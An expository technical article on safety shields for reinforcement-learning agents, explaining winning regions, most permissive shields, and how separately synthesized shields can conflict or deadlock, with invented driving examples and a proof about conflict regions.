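# Conflicts and deadlocks among independently synthesized safety shields

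## What a single shield guarantees, and why shields are built separately

A safety shield sits between an agent, such as a robot, a vehicle or a learning program, and its environment. While the agent runs, the shield restricts it to actions after which it can still satisfy a given safety property. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Such an agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them cause damage. A shield blocks those actions during and after training.

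Most real systems have more than one safety requirement, and many have more than one agent. Engineers therefore often compute several shields, each without regard to the others. Even if every shield is correct, the set can still fail. In some state, one shield may allow only braking while another allows only driving on, so no action is allowed by both. The shields may also let the agent enter a state from which it can no longer avoid such a conflict. How these failures arise depends on what a single shield guarantees.

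### The game between agent and environment

Shields rely on a model of the world as a turn-based game with a finite set S of states. In a state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment then picks the next state from the set T(s, a) of possible successors. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses this form. Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first, by showing the agent an observation, and the theory below carries over to that order with small changes.

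Reinforcement learning normally describes the environment by a Markov decision process, a model that gives each successor a probability. The game keeps only whether each transition is possible. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) include a transition in the game exactly when its probability is greater than zero, so a one-in-a-million event is treated the same as a coin toss. This worst-case view gives an absolute guarantee, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it may be overly conservative.

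This text uses an invented driving example throughout. A car starts in state s, where it can choose *long*, which completes the trip by a long road and returns the car to s, or *short*, which takes it to state m, the mouth of a tunnel. In m, its only action is *enter*. The environment then returns the car to s with probability 0.9 or moves it to state c with probability 0.1. In c, there is a stopped car ahead and a truck close behind. The car can *brake*, in which case the truck hits it (state b, the rear collision), or *drive on* and hit the stopped car (state f, the front collision). Both collision states are absorbing because their only action, *stay*, leads back to the same state. Property 1 forbids f, and Property 2 forbids b.

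Each of these is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. In the simplest case, a safety property is a set φ of safe states that the agent must never leave. Property 1 is the set {s, m, c, b}, and property 2 is the set {s, m, c, f}.

Some safety properties concern the past as well as the present. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve must also stay in its new setting for at least three seconds each time the controller opens or closes it. The water level alone doesn't show whether closing the valve now would break that rule. The standard solution is an automaton, a small machine that tracks events step by step and stores only as much of the history as the property requires. For every safety property written in linear temporal logic, the usual language for such requirements,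 a finite automaton exists that recognises exactly the bad prefixes, meaning the finite histories that no continuation can make satisfy the property. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds its shields on this fact. Pairing each state of the world with each state of the automaton gives a product game, in which the property is again a plain set of safe states. The product game for the water tank has 602 states, counting both safe and unsafe ones.

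### The winning region

A shield must intervene while the system can still avoid an unsafe state, which may be several steps before it would reach one. In the water tank, the inflow can reach 2 litres per second and the outflow can be zero, so a valve that stays open for three seconds may add 6 litres. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

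The tool for this kind of planning ahead is the controllable predecessor. For a set X of states,

CPre(X) = { s ∈ S : there is an action a with T(s, a) ⊆ X }.

In words, CPre(X) contains the states in which the agent has at least one action that lands in X whatever the environment does. The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can stay in φ for ever against every behaviour of the environment, and it satisfies

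W = νX. φ ∩ CPre(X).

The letter ν means "greatest fixed point", so W is the largest set X that equals φ ∩ CPre(X). The formula also gives an algorithm for computing W. It starts with X₀ = S and computes X₁ = φ ∩ CPre(X₀), then X₂ = φ ∩ CPre(X₁), and so on until a round changes nothing. The algorithm terminates because the sets can only shrink and S is finite. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses the algorithm in this form.

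The computation leaves exactly the winning states. The first round removes the unsafe states, and each later round removes a state only if every action there has some successor that an earlier round removed. From a removed state, the environment can keep picking such successors until the play reaches an unsafe state after finitely many steps, so no removed state is winning. From every remaining state, the agent has an action that keeps it among the remaining states, so it can avoid unsafe states forever.

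Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this discarding with a drone that flies over a grid of cells in a south-west wind. From one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, and either way a gust can carry it into the building. That cell is therefore discarded, although the drone has not hit anything yet. Further rounds remove cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps. A program that works backwards from the unsafe states does all this in time proportional to the number of transitions in the game, as *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) also notes.

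The driving example needs hardly any rounds. For property 1 the first round removes f and leaves {s, m, c, b}. In the second round s stays, since *long* leads back to s. The tunnel mouth m stays because both possible successors, s and c, are in the set. State c stays because *brake* leads to b, which is in the set too, and b stays because it leads only to itself. Nothing more drops out, so

W₁ = {s, m, c, b}.

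For property 2 the same steps go through with *drive on* in place of *brake*, and

W₂ = {s, m, c, f}.

The winning region W₁ contains a collision because it is defined for property 1 alone, and a car that the truck has already hit will never reach f.

### The most permissive shield, and why it never runs out of actions

Once W is known, the shield follows at once. In a state s of W, the most permissive shield allows an action a exactly when T(s, a) ⊆ W, that is, when every possible successor lies in the winning region. In the driving example this gives:

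| State | Available actions | Shield 1 (never f) | Shield 2 (never b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | long, short | long, short | long, short |
| m | enter | enter | enter |
| c | brake, drive on | brake | drive on |
| b | stay | stay | none (b is outside W₂) |
| f | stay | none (f is outside W₁) | stay |

The proof that such a shield always leaves the agent an action follows Alshiekh and colleagues. Let s be any state in W. Since W = φ ∩ CPre(W), the state s lies in CPre(W), so by the definition of CPre there is an action whose successors all lie in W. The shield allows exactly those actions, so at least one action is allowed in s. Whichever allowed action the agent takes and whichever successor the environment picks, the new state is also in W, and the same argument applies. A play that begins in W therefore always has an allowed action and, because W is a subset of φ, never reaches an unsafe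 state.

The same construction also yields a shield that forbids only what it must. If another shield allowed an action with a possible successor outside W, the environment could choose that successor and from there force a violation, whatever the agent did next. So no correct shield allows more than this one. Brorholt and colleagues show that the most permissive shield is unique and is the union of all correct shields for the property. It never interferes with an agent that already behaves safely under every behaviour of the environment.

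All of this depends on the property being an absolute safety property. Corsi and colleagues point out that other requirements, such as liveness (something good must eventually happen), do not in general have a unique most permissive controller. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield is both safe and maximally permissive when the requirement is only that the agent reach bad states with probability at most some λ. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and whose total risk over four steps must not exceed 10 per cent. Suppose a shield allows an action whenever the agent could still meet the limit by choosing only the harmless action from then on, ignoring the risks already taken. It will allow the risky action every time, and an agent that takes it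 at all four steps has about a 34 per cent chance of disaster.

The guarantee also depends on the model. Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from a coarse abstraction of the environment and count every state in which the real environment has departed from that abstraction as already won. This is reasonable for the computation, since a shield can only be correct for environments that fit its model, but the proof covers nothing after such a departure. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn the safety-relevant dynamics from samples because, they remark, designers seldom know them in practice. Their guarantee therefore holds with high confidence rather than with certainty. Given one absolute safety property, one correct model and a start in W, the argument above still holds and the shield cannot deadlock.

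### Masking actions and replacing them

A shield can apply its set of allowed actions in two ways. A masking shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it "preemptive", others a pre-shield) gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In state c, shield 1 would give the car a list containing only *brake*. A replacing shield ("post-posed", or post-shield) acts after the agent chooses. It passes an allowed action on unchanged and replaces a forbidden one with an allowed one, so in c it would change *drive on* to *brake*. Corsi and colleagues instead use "pre-shielding" for shields that operate during training and "post-shielding" for those that accompany a finished controller.

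Masking suits learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Könighofer and colleagues name two common algorithms with versions that do this, proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies the shield as a yes-or-no mask at every step of training. The learner still chooses among the safe actions, since it is the part of the system that learns from rewards.

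A replacing shield works with almost any agent, including one that is already trained and whose inner workings are unknown, but the designer has to choose which action to substitute. Any allowed action preserves safety. Alshiekh and colleagues let the shield use an arbitrary fixed one or, if the agent ranks its preferred actions, the highest-ranked safe one. Corsi and colleagues use the allowed input closest to the proposed one, and note that this doesn't guarantee good long-term performance. When the shield replaces an action during training, the reward belongs to the substitute, but a careless implementation credits it to the rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the same reward as the substitute. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training, because the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

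A single shield gives the same safety guarantee whether it masks disallowed actions or replaces them, because both arrangements use the same set of allowed actions. The arrangements differ when there are two shields. Masks combine by intersection, so an action is allowed only if both masks allow it. When replacing shields are placed one after the other, the later one can overwrite the earlier one's correction with an action that the earlier one forbids.

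### Why designers compute several shields

One could avoid all such questions by treating the requirements as a single property and solving a single game. This is sometimes sensible, but the main obstacle is size. Solving a game takes time proportional to its size, which grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the world, as Brorholt and colleagues stress. Automata enlarge it further. For a world with 1,000 states and ten properties, each with a four-state automaton, ten separate games have 4,000 states each, while the joint game can have 1,000 × 4¹⁰, or about a billion. *Stability in Graphs and Games* (2016) finds the same multiplication when it combines strategies that need memory, where the combined strategy has as many memory states as the product of the individual numbers.

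Even a requirement that looks simple can need a lot of memory. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for a vehicle whose state is just its position. They prove that limiting the k-th derivative of position requires a shield that remembers the last k positions, and that in general fewer are not enough. The running time of their direct method grows as |S|^(k+1) times the number of actions, where |S| is the number of positions, so for a jerk limit (k = 3) it grows with the fourth power of the number of positions.

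With several agents, the joint game has to contain every combination of their states and every combination of their actions. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that synthesizing one central shield failed for more than two agents on its grid maps, while shields that each covered one part of the map coped with four agents in other test cases. Brorholt and colleagues compute one shield per agent, which cuts synthesis in their case studies from hours to seconds. A central shield also needs the observations of all the agents and must reach all of them before they act, whereas a shield for one agent can work from what that agent observes, without any communication during operation. However, *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one method of splitting up a central shield requires the safe combinations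 of actions to break down into independent permissions for each agent. If it is safe for either of two cars to enter a junction but not for both, no such permissions express the rule exactly.

Shields are also built separately because some requirements become known only while the system is running. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot exploring unknown territory, whose sensors detect an obstacle only when it is close. The designer knows which obstacles are possible but not which ones the robot will meet. Any subset may appear, so ten possible obstacles give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different safety properties. Preparing a shield for each property is wasteful and becomes infeasible with more obstacles, while computing the right shield at run time may take too long. They therefore prepare ten reusable shields, one per obstacle, and combine those that apply at each moment.

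Such reuse works only if the combination is sound. The obvious way to combine shields is to allow only the actions that all of them allow. Corsi and colleagues start from that intersection, then run a further computation to remove dead ends. *Stability in Graphs and Games* gives the reason in its own setting, which is that the intersection may be empty. The no-deadlock proof does not rule this out, because it shows that each shield allows some action in every state of its own winning region, but not that two shields allow the same one. Brorholt and colleagues therefore define the composition of two strategies only when they are compatible, meaning that they share at least one action in every state. The two shields of the driving example are not compatible because they share no action in c.

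## States in which the shields allow no common action

In symbols, two strategies σ₁ and σ₂ are compatible in the sense of Brorholt and colleagues if

σ₁(s) ∩ σ₂(s) ≠ ∅ for every state s.

σ(s) is the set of actions that a strategy σ allows in state s, which by definition is never empty. The composition of σ₁ and σ₂ allows exactly the actions in σ₁(s) ∩ σ₂(s). If this intersection is empty in any state, the result is not a strategy, so the composition does not exist.

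The paper has two soundness theorems, one for shields that each work from a partial view of the system and one for shields that also rely on each other's guarantees. Under both, the combined shield enforces the whole property if the composition exists, but neither theorem provides a test for whether it does.

A single shield guarantees that every allowed action is safe and that there is always an allowed action. Intersecting shields preserves the first guarantee. If both most permissive shields allow a in s, then T(s, a) lies inside both W₁ and W₂, so every possible successor is still winning for each property. The second guarantee can fail, because a state may be blocked, meaning that each shield allows some action there but no action is allowed by all of them.

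In the driving example, c is the only blocked state. The shields agree completely in s and m. In b and f, one shield allows no action because the car has already violated that shield's property. In c, the car has not yet violated either property, and c belongs to both W₁ and W₂.

When the two shields have no allowed action in common, the car must still act, because the game doesn't include doing nothing as a move. Something other than the two shields will then determine what the car does next.

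### Specification conflicts and avoidable conflicts

Both actions available in state c end in a collision, so no other pair of shields would help. This is a specification conflict, meaning a clash in a state from which no strategy could satisfy all the properties.

Other clashes come from the shields themselves. Suppose a car on a narrow stretch of road can pass on the left (L), in the middle (M) or on the right (R). Property A forbids touching a barrier on the right, and property B forbids touching a cyclist on the left. The middle is wide enough to clear both. The most permissive shields therefore allow {L, M} for A and {M, R} for B, so M is the only action both allow.

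If the designer of each shield wanted extra clearance, shield A might allow only L and shield B only R. Both shields would still be correct, because L avoids the barrier, R avoids the cyclist, and neither shield ever runs out of actions by itself. Together they would allow no action, although M would satisfy both properties. This conflict is avoidable because it arises only when a shield forbids more than its property requires.

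One can tell the two apart by replacing the actual shields with the most permissive ones. If these still share no action in s, then every action there has a possible successor outside W₁ or outside W₂. The environment can pick that successor and force a violation of the corresponding property, so s is a specification conflict. A clash in the joint winning region W₁₂ is therefore always avoidable. If the most permissive shields share an action, the clash in s disappears, but that action may still lead to another clash later, as *enter* can in the driving example.

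A shield can be stricter than necessary because its designers added safety margins or simplified the model conservatively. A replacing shield that always substitutes the same fixed action is also stricter than it looks, because whenever it intervenes, it acts like a mask that allows only that action. Excess strictness reduces the agent's performance even with one shield, and with two it can also remove the guarantee that some action is allowed by both.

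### Why checking pairs is not enough

It is tempting to test a collection of shields two at a time. Take three actions a, b and c (unrelated to the states b and c above) and three shields that allow

{a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}.

Three shields that allow the action sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} have no action in common, although any two of them do. The same thing happens with any number n of shields and n actions if each shield forbids a different action, because any n − 1 of the shields still share an action that the remaining one forbids. Checking smaller groups is therefore not sufficient in general, and one has to intersect all the sets. This takes little computation in a single state, since a program only has to go through the actions and look for one that every shield allows. It is much harder to do for every state that the system might reach.

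Checking the shields in pairs is enough when there is one continuous input, such as acceleration, and every shield allows a closed interval of values. The values that all the shields allow run from the largest lower bound to the smallest upper bound. If no such value exists, the largest lower bound is greater than the smallest upper bound, so the two shields with those bounds already conflict with each other. For example, three shields might allow accelerations in [−8, −1], [−3, 2] and [−4, 4] metres per second squared. The largest lower bound is −3 and the smallest upper bound is −1, so all three shields allow any acceleration in [−3, −1].

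Helly's theorem extends this to inputs with m dimensions. A finite family of at least m + 1 convex sets has a point in common if every m + 1 of them do. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.) For m = 1 this gives pairs. A car with steering and acceleration has m = 2, so one has to check triples rather than pairs. For example, the constraints u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ −1 are compatible two at a time but not all together. The quadratic programs inside continuous safety filters can become infeasible in this way.

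The set of actions a shield allows is not always convex. A car that must steer around an obstacle can go left or right, so its allowed steering values might be [−3, −1] together with [1, 3]. Suppose two more shields allow [−2, 0] and [0, 2]. Any two of the three sets overlap, but no value is in all three, because the two added shields share only 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. The discrete example fails for the same reason, since the set {a, c} has a gap at b when the actions are ordered a, b, c.

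### Shields built on different models

The shields so far have differed only in their properties, but in practice they often differ in their models of the environment too. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* recommends a separate abstraction for each property, keeping only the state features relevant to that property. Its software can also model the environment either as random, with known probabilities, or as an adversary that always takes the worst possible action.

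The choice of environment model can by itself make two shields clash. On the narrow road, suppose that a gust of wind has a 1 per cent chance of pushing a car in the middle into the barrier. A shield for property A that models the wind as random and tolerates a 5 per cent risk allows {L, M}. If the designer models the wind as an adversary instead, M is certain to end in a crash, so the shield allows only L. Shield B, whose model contains no wind, allows {M, R} in both cases. The two shields therefore have M in common under the random model and no action in common under the adversarial one. If the adversarial model is correct, this is a specification conflict, because no action keeps both properties. If the random model is correct, it is not, because M keeps both within the tolerated risk.

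An assumption can also remove a clash. If the designer of shield 2 in the driving example assumes that the truck always leaves enough room to stop, shield 2 allows both actions in c, so both shields allow *brake*. The guarantee against a rear collision then holds only if the truck driver leaves that much room.

Shields can also lack a common action when each observes only part of the state. Brorholt and colleagues give an example with two components, each of which starts at 0 and can stay there or move to 1. Only the state (1, 1) is unsafe, and each component's shield observes only that component. If a shield counted the value 1 as safe because some safe state contains it, both shields would allow the move and the system could end in (1, 1). The paper therefore counts an observed value as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. Only 0 meets this condition, so each shield forbids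 its component to move. The combination is now sound, but it also forbids the harmless states (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose a third shield requires at least one component to move. Moving exactly one component would be safe and meet this requirement, but the three shields share no action, only because neither component's shield observes the other component.

### Intersecting shields when the agent cannot see its state

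Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, intersect shields for an agent with limited sensing. The agent tracks its belief support, the set of states it might be in given its past observations and actions. A shield has to choose actions that are safe in every state in that set. The number of possible belief supports grows exponentially with the number of states, so a central shield soon becomes impractical to compute.

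The remedy is to divide the model into overlapping parts. In one test environment, a grid with traps, the parts are the four quadrants. Each part also includes the cells just across its border. In that part's model, an agent that enters one of these cells stays there permanently, because the neighbouring part covers what happens next. At run time, each part's sub-shield receives the portion of the belief support that lies in that part and returns a set of allowed actions. The agent may take only actions that appear in every returned set.

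For a trap grid of size 16, compositional synthesis took 1,504 seconds, compared with 6,314 for the central method. For size 20, compositional synthesis took 1,605 seconds, while the central method ran out of time. The paper proves that no sequence of actions allowed by the combined shield ever reaches a forbidden state. In the experiments, agents with sub-shields committed no violations during or after training, compared with an average of 3,153 during training without a shield.

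The paper does not address the case where the intersection is empty. Its algorithm returns the intersection, and the safety proof assumes that the agent takes an action the combined shield allows at each step. If there is no such action, the theorem still holds because it only concerns allowed actions, but it gives the agent no guidance.

Suppose the agent could be in either cell x in the top-left quadrant or cell y in the top-right one. Only *right* is safe in x, and only *left* is safe in y, so one sub-shield returns {right}, the other returns {left}, and they have no action in common. A central shield would have classified the belief support {x, y} as losing and kept the agent out of it. Each sub-shield checks only one of the two cells and does not detect the conflict.

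During training, 75 per cent of runs with sub-shields succeeded, compared with 90 per cent with a central shield. After training, both reached 95 per cent. Carr and colleagues attribute the slower start to sub-shields being less effective at steering the agent to its goal. They do not report how often the sub-shields allowed no common action, so it is unclear whether this contributed.

### When one shield blocks by itself

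A single shield can sometimes leave no allowed action, even without a conflict between shields. The proof that a single shield cannot deadlock covers absolute safety properties and states in the winning region. Shields that tolerate some risk follow other rules, and some of them can block every action on their own.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare the risk of each action with the lowest risk available. Let val(a) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible, and let opt be the smallest such value in the current state. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a when

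δ · val(a) ≤ opt.

The safest action always passes this test, so the shield always leaves at least one action available. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all of them. But the test doesn't limit absolute risk, so if every action is dangerous, the shield still allows the least dangerous one. On the largest Pac-Man maze in the paper, with four ghosts, the shielded learner always had an action available but had a win rate of zero during training.

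The alternative is an absolute threshold λ, which allows an action only if its risk is at most λ. Jansen and colleagues discuss a strict version, which calculates risk by assuming that the agent makes the worst choices from then on, and warn that the resulting system may deadlock. Their warning applies to any absolute threshold, since the risk of every available action may exceed it.

This example uses invented numbers for the narrow road to illustrate how the cases differ. The risks for property A are 0.01 for L, 0.02 for M and 0.40 for R, and the risks for property B are 0.40 for L, 0.02 for M and 0.01 for R.

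| Rule | Shield A allows | Shield B allows | Both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, δ = 1 | L | R | nothing (conflict) |
| Relative, δ = 0.5 | L, M | M, R | M |
| Absolute, λ = 0.05 | L, M | M, R | M |
| Absolute, λ = 0.015 | L | R | nothing (conflict) |
| Absolute, λ = 0.005 | nothing | nothing | nothing (each blocks by itself) |

A shield blocks alone only in the last row. The final intersection is empty in three of the five rows, so it helps to record each shield's output separately to tell these cases apart. The first row also shows that two shields can conflict even when neither can ever block by itself.

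Combining the risks before applying the test can avoid that clash. Jansen and colleagues calculate the risk of a crash with each adversary separately and combine the results by the inclusion–exclusion principle, which for two independent events gives p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. On the narrow road this gives about 0.04 for M and 0.41 for each of L and R, so a relative shield that uses the combined risk keeps M even at δ = 1. However, they calculate each separate risk as if the agent will later do whatever is best against that one danger. In the driving example, the separate risks of entering the tunnel are both zero, because in c the car could avoid either collision alone, so the formula gives a combined risk of zero. The true risk is at least 0.1, since the car reaches c with that probability and cannot avoid both collisions there.

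Hamel-De le Court and colleagues enforce an absolute limit on total risk without blocking. Their shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of failure that the agent may still use up. It allows a random choice of actions only if the agent can divide the current budget among the possible successor states so that each gets at least its unavoidable risk. If the starting budget covers the unavoidable risk of the initial state, the shield always allows at least the safest action. Otherwise, no such shield exists. In their experiments, the budget was insufficient when the program had too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities well.

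Two of these shields can still conflict. In c, a shield for property 1 with budget y₁ allows *drive on* with probability at most y₁, and a shield for property 2 with budget y₂ allows *brake* with probability at most y₂. The two probabilities must add to 1, so both shields permit a choice only if y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1. With budgets of 0.05 each, c is still blocked.

### What learning software does with an empty mask

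A mask is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each allowed action. If two masks have no allowed action in common, combining them gives a list of zeros, which the learning program then has to handle.

Many learners use a neural network that gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. To mask an action, the program changes its score before this step. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) sets the score to minus infinity, so its exponential is 0. If three actions have equal scores and one is masked, the probabilities become ½, ½ and 0. If all the actions are masked, every exponential is 0 and the calculation becomes 0/0. The program gets "not a number" instead of a probability and usually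 crashes or passes the bad value on to later calculations, so somebody will notice the failure.

Other programs use a large negative number M, such as −10⁸, in place of minus infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) describes this as the usual method. If every score is M, softmax gives every action the same probability. In state c the car would choose between *brake* and *drive on* at random, with no error message.

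The outcome also depends on how the mask is implemented. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes adding M to the scores of forbidden actions. If every action is forbidden, every score changes by the same amount and softmax gives the same probabilities as before, so apart from rounding errors the agent would follow its original policy as if there were no shield. The paper states that masking brings the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero only if at least one valid action remains.

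The learner also gets little useful feedback from such a step. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* shows that the gradient, which adjusts the scores during training, is zero for masked actions. When the program has replaced every score with a constant, training doesn't correct what the policy did in that state. The policy can still learn from the crash to avoid the earlier actions that led there, if the algorithm passes the penalty back to them.

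Random exploration often does not use the network. Gymnasium, a standard Python interface between learning programs and their environments, has a function that picks a random action from those the mask allows. If the mask contains only zeros, the function returns the lowest-numbered action. Gymnasium applies the same rule to agents that choose several actions at once. In c, the outcome would depend on whether the programmer listed *brake* or *drive on* first.

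The shielding software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* handles empty action sets, but only for one shield at a time. When the risk of every action exceeds an absolute threshold, the software marks the state as "dangerous" and allows the actions with the lowest risk. Suppose a user builds two such shields for the driving example, with a threshold of 0.05, and multiplies their masks. In state c, *brake* has zero risk under shield 1, and *drive on* has zero risk under shield 2. Neither shield marks the state as dangerous, so neither fallback applies, and the product is a list of zeros. The paper trains its agents with a version of proximal policy optimization that replaces the scores of masked actions with a large negative number. Given a mask of all zeros, this algorithm would choose between the two collisions at random. A user who combines masks therefore has to check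 that at least one action is left before passing the mask to the learner.

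## States from which a clash can no longer be avoided

A program that checks the combined mask before each step detects a blocked state only on arrival, which is too late in the driving example. At the tunnel mouth m, both shields allow *enter*, but the next state may be c, where every action ends in a collision. The car can be sure of avoiding c only by staying out of the tunnel, and it makes that choice in s, two steps before the shields disagree.

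### The joint winning region

The joint winning region contains the states from which one strategy can keep both properties for ever:

W₁₂ = νX. φ₁ ∩ φ₂ ∩ CPre(X).

This is the formula for a single winning region, applied to the states that satisfy both properties. Membership in W₁ ∩ W₂ is a weaker condition, because it means only that some strategy keeps property 1 and some strategy keeps property 2. These may be different strategies, and the agent can follow only one.

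A strategy that keeps both properties also keeps each of them, so W₁₂ is always contained in W₁ ∩ W₂. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games*, prove this inclusion for controllers of digital circuits. They also show that the joint computation may start from the intersection of the separate solutions, which can make it cheaper. The states by which the intersection is too large form the conflict region:

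(W₁ ∩ W₂) \ W₁₂.

For the driving example, the fixed-point computation runs as follows.

| Round | Remaining states | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | s, m, c, b, f | | |
| 1 | s, m, c | b, f | b violates property 2 and f violates property 1 |
| 2 | s, m | c | *brake* leads to b and *drive on* leads to f |
| 3 | s | m | after *enter*, the environment can move the car to c |
| 4 | s | none | *long* leads from s back to s |

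So W₁₂ = {s}. The separate winning regions share s, m and c, so the conflict region is {m, c}. Only c is blocked. In m the shields agree completely, but the environment can cause the clash in one step. State s is in the joint winning region because the car can choose *long* every time, although both shields also allow *short* there.

### The conflict region and blocked states

The following theorem holds for any finite game and the most permissive shields for φ₁ and φ₂. A state in W₁ ∩ W₂ belongs to the conflict region exactly when the environment can force the play into a blocked state against an agent that takes only actions both shields allow. A blocked state counts as forced in zero steps.

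In this proof, V denotes W₁ ∩ W₂. Both shields allow action a in state s exactly when T(s, a) ⊆ V, by the definition of the most permissive shield. A state in V is therefore blocked exactly when it lies outside CPre(V).

We compute W₁₂ by starting with V₀ = V and taking Vᵢ = V ∩ CPre(Vᵢ₋₁) until a round changes nothing. No round removes a state of W₁₂, because each of these states has an action that keeps the system in W₁₂. When the rounds stop, every remaining state satisfies both properties and has an action that keeps the system among the remaining states, so all of them belong to W₁₂ and the removed states are exactly the conflict region.

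Each state of the conflict region has a rank, the number of the round that removes it. The states of rank 1 are the blocked states, those outside CPre(V). In a state of rank i > 1, every action that both shields allow has a possible successor outside Vᵢ₋₁, because round i removed the state. This successor is still in V, because both shields allow the action, so an earlier round removed it and its rank is lower than i. The environment can pick such a successor at every step, which lowers the rank each time and brings the play to a blocked state after at most i − 1 steps.

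From a state in W₁₂, however, the agent has an action whose successors all lie in W₁₂. These successors are also in V, so both shields allow the action. The agent can keep choosing such actions forever without reaching a blocked state, whatever the environment does. This completes the proof.

In the driving example, c has rank 1 and m has rank 2, but ranks can be much higher. If the tunnel had 50 sections and the stopped car could appear only after the last one, the shields would agree in all 50, and a program that searched ten steps ahead from the tunnel mouth would find no clash. No rank exceeds the number of states in the conflict region, because every round before the last removes at least one state.

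The conflict region depends only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it, because the most permissive strategy of a safety game needs no memory. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates this result from the classical theory.

The theorem also implies that the conflict region is empty exactly when V contains no blocked state, because every blocked state is in the region and the environment can force a blocked state from every state in it. A program can test this by checking each state in V once for a common action. If every state has one, then W₁₂ = W₁ ∩ W₂ and the intersected shields are already the most permissive shield for both properties. If some state has none, earlier states may also be in the conflict region, and the further rounds are needed to identify them.

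The same proof works for any number of shields, with V as the intersection of all their winning regions. Solving the joint game separately for each pair of shields can miss blocked states. For example, each pair among three shields may share an allowed action in some state, even though no action is allowed by all three. That state can lie in all three pairwise joint winning regions and still be blocked for the three shields together.

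It is hard to say how often conflict regions occur in practice. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* reports that conflicts between separately computed strategies were rare in its benchmarks, but many of the goals it studies concern only what happens infinitely often. The paper resolves a conflict by requiring the play to eventually stop visiting the affected states, so a few visits do no harm. For a safety shield, even one visit to a blocked state is a failure.

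### What the intersected shields still guarantee

Intersected shields prevent violations until a block occurs. Every action that both shields allow keeps the play in V, and every state in V satisfies both properties, so the car has hit nothing when it arrives in c. The protection ends at a blocked state, because when each shield is as permissive as possible, every such state is a specification conflict.

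This makes the failure hard to detect in testing. The intersected shields allow no violations before the first block, so a test that only counts violations gives them a perfect score if the tester stops each run there.

The intersection also does not keep the agent out of the conflict region. Each shield checks whether the next state is winning for its own property, and both m and c pass both checks. The most permissive shield for the joint property checks against W₁₂ instead:

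| State | Shield 1 | Shield 2 | Both allow | Joint shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | long, short | long, short | long, short | long |
| m | enter | enter | enter | none (m is outside W₁₂) |
| c | brake | drive on | nothing | none (c is outside W₁₂) |

For a car that starts in s, the only difference is that the joint shield forbids *short*. A learning program rewarded more for quicker trips will tend to choose *short*.

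Limits on position and acceleration can clash in the same way. Cano and colleagues describe a car on a road between two walls. If the road is wide enough and the car can change speed freely, it can avoid the walls from any position between them. Once they also limit its speed and acceleration, positions near a wall may become losing. They treat the limits as one property, so their shield keeps the car away from such positions.

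Suppose instead that a designer computes two shields for a simplified version of this car. In each step, the car moves forward 0 to 6 whole cells. Property P forbids passing cell 10. Property A forbids changing the distance moved by more than one cell from one step to the next. The car can easily satisfy P alone by stopping at once, or A alone by holding its speed.

Suppose the car is in cell 5 and has just moved 4 cells. Shield P allows moves of up to 5 cells and shield A allows 3, 4 or 5, so they have three moves in common, including one that speeds the car up. But the car needs another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop without breaking property A, and only 5 remain. If it brakes as hard as A allows, it moves 3 cells and then 2, reaching cell 10, where shield P allows only a move of 0 cells and shield A requires at least 1. From cell 4 at the same speed, the car could have stopped in time.

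### Random environments

The theorem assumes an environment that may always choose the worst successor. If the environment is random instead, the regions stay the same, because the game includes every transition with positive probability. In this case, the conflict region contains exactly the states of W₁ ∩ W₂ from which the agent cannot reduce the probability of a block to zero while obeying both shields.

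Let p be the smallest positive transition probability. From a state of rank i, every common action leads to a lower rank with probability at least p. The play therefore reaches a blocked state with probability at least pⁱ⁻¹. From a state in W₁₂, the agent can reduce this probability to zero by staying in W₁₂.

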